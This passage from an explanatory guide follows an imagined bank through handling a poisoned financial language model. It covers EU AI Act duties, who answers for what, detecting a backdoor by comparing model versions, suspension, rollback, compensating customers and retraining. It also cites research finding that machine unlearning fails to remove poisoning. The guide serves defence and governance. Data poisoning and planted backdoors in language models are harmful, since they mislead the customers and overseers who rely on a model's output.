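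Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also reduce the risk that biased output influences later input. A bank creates this kind of loop when it trains on its own model's labels.

This duty does not apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. In finance, the listed uses include judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The creditworthiness category excludes systems for detecting fraud, and a model that scores news for a trading desk is not on the list. Much of what this imagined bank does with its model would therefore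 fall outside Article 15 even after 2027.

### Who answers for what

Departments can easily do their own jobs and still leave nobody responsible for the accuracy of training data. For example, a purchasing manager checks the labelling contractor's price, a developer checks the file format, and a validator checks the model's accuracy against labels from the same contractor, but nobody checks whether the labels are correct.

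The US guidance recommends naming the people responsible for each stage, without prescribing job titles. The bank could divide the work like this:

| Person | Answers for | Needs the authority to |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the business that uses the model | Permitted uses, losses, treatment of customers | Run the service without the model |
| Data owner | Sources, labels, provenance record | Reject or withdraw a source |
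| Lead developer | Training settings, saved versions | Delay training until the data is ready |
| Independent validator | Tests before and after release | Block the model's release |
| Supplier manager | Contracts, supplier's notices, access to old versions | Demand records or change supplier |
| Head of security | Access logs, suspected tampering | Freeze accounts and preserve evidence |
| Internal auditor | Whether the others follow the bank's rules | Report directly to the board |

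One person on duty also needs the power to suspend the model immediately. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the model's trades. If a rising market makes the damaged model look profitable, as it did in Wang and Saxena's experiment, the trading desk will have a strong reason to keep it running.

### Notice the fault and stop the damage

Warning signs can come from outside the model, such as a cluster of complaints or a supplier's admission that someone altered its files. The bank can also keep last year's version running in the background and compare the two versions' answers. Suppose they normally disagree on 5% of headlines, but disagree on nine of the latest 30 about Norvale. If disagreements were independent, nine or more would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 groups of 30. The cause may be innocent, such as a merger that postdates the older version's training data, but the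 bank should investigate the same day. The comparison won't help if the same poisoning affected both versions.

The bank will rarely be certain of poisoning when it has to decide whether to suspend the model. It can compare the costs instead:

suspend if chance of damage × daily cost of damage > daily cost of suspension

In the invented incident, bad advice costs about €8,300 a day in compensation and later review. If people could answer the customers' questions for an extra €2,000 a day, the bank should suspend the advice service once it puts the chance that the model is damaged above about 24%. Its legal duties to customers may require it to act sooner.

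Blocking only questions and headlines about Norvale limits the disruption but leaves the bank exposed to any faults it has not found, and an attacker can plant several backdoors in one model. A partial block makes more sense for low-risk work, such as drafting internal summaries that people check, than for customer advice.

Before anyone repairs anything, the security team should copy the model, training files, instructions and logs, because overwriting the faulty model may destroy the only evidence of how the fault got in. The bank should also stop the suspended model's recent output from entering the archive or training other models.

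### Return to a saved version

A saved version of the model is useful only if the bank made it before the poisoned data entered the training set. If an attacker planted false articles three years ago and the bank retrains every year, the last three versions may all be affected. Staff should test the saved versions from newest to oldest and restore the first one that passes both the test for the suspected fault and the wider backdoor tests.

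The same tests help to find the source. Suppose the bank started with 50 million documents and has added 20 million a year for three years. If the second year's version is normal and the third year's is biased towards Norvale, investigators can begin with the 20 million documents added in between, then narrow the search to those that mention the company. They should also check documents added earlier, because an attacker might have planted 150 documents in one year and 100 in the next, and only the combined number was large enough to change the model.

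Each saved copy should include everything needed to run the model again (parameters, software, settings and instructions), along with a hash and the original test results. If the model looks up reference documents, the bank also needs a clean copy of those, because restoring old parameters won't help if the model still retrieves a false press release. For a rented model, the bank depends on the supplier to keep the old version available, so the contract should require this.

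The older version will know less about recent events and may misread headlines about new companies or rules, so the bank may have to have people assess those headlines until it has a new model. A bank with no clean version can use a simpler tool, such as a sentiment dictionary, although Kirtac's results suggest it will score complicated articles less accurately.

### Put right the decisions already made

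Suspending the model doesn't help customers who have already followed its advice. To find them, the bank needs a log of each question, the model version that answered it, the answer, and what the customer or employee did next. It can then give the same 20,000 questions to the restored version and compare the new answers with the logged ones.

Many differences will be harmless, because language models often phrase the same answer in several ways. Another model can sort the pairs by whether the recommendation changed, so that reviewers can read the serious cases first. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the pairs that seem to agree, since the restored version could share the fault. This gives the bank a better estimate of the increase in errors than the assumed 3%, and it may not have to read every answer, at ten minutes each.

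Compensation depends on what would have happened with suitable advice. Suppose a customer followed the model's advice and moved €20,000 from a savings account into a speculative fund, which has since fallen to €15,000. The savings account would have grown to €20,400, so the customer has lost €5,400. If the fund has risen instead, the firm may owe nothing yet, but the customer still has an investment that is too risky and needs to be told. The firm can't wait for a complaint, because a customer whose fund has risen is unlikely to make one.

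Fraud and trading decisions need similar checks. The bank can rerun past payments through the restored model and investigate any it flags that the damaged model did not. It should also identify trading positions it still holds because of the faulty scores. Selling them all at once could move the price against the bank, so the trading desk may need to sell over several days.

The bank also has to remove the damaged model's output from its records. Staff should mark the model's labels and summaries as unreliable, withdraw research notes that relied on them, and list every student model trained on its answers. Otherwise, the next training run could reintroduce the fault.

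### Retrain, or try to unlearn

Repeating the training without the poisoned documents is usually affordable for the part that the bank did itself. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at

6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and the bank's 50 billion tokens, this is 2.4 × 10²¹ calculations. A graphics processor that completes 400 trillion a second would need about 1,700 hours. At an assumed €3 an hour, the computing costs about €5,000, far less than the €150,000 in the loss estimate. Most of the €150,000 would pay people to find the poison and test the result.

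The bank should start again from the downloaded model, or from a version it knows is clean. Training the damaged model further on good data is quicker but can leave part of the fault in place, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with insecure code.

Machine unlearning methods may repair a model faster. They adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain examples. One simple method trains the model to give those examples a lower probability, while training it on other data to preserve its normal performance.

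In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. A model can stop reproducing an example but keep the behaviour it learned from that example, so a bank that checks only whether the false text has gone could wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

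Repairs can also fail when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. Goel and colleagues studied this with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). Most methods, including full retraining without the identified examples, worked only if the researchers had identified most of the manipulated data. One method had limited success when given only a small part of the poisoned data, but that doesn't show it would work on a financial language model.

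Unlearning also helps little in the cases where a bank would want it most. If the bank has a complete list of the poisoned documents in its own corpus, it can retrain without them for about €5,000 of computing. If the poison is in the downloaded model, retraining is far harder. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 300 times as many as the bank's corpus, and the bank doesn't have that text. Without the text, the bank also can't list what an unlearning method should remove, so choosing a different base model is safer.

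Whichever repair the bank chooses, the validator should set the pass marks before seeing the results. The repaired model has to pass the test that revealed the fault, the wider backdoor tests and the normal accuracy tests. The validator should also check whether the clean-up itself damaged the model. For example, if investigators deleted every article about Norvale, the model may no longer favour the company, but it may also fail to recognise the names of its subsidiaries or describe its business correctly.

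The repaired model can then run for a few weeks without making decisions, while staff compare its answers with those of the people and older tools doing the work. After that, the bank can let it handle a small share of cases and keep the saved version ready in case the fault returns.
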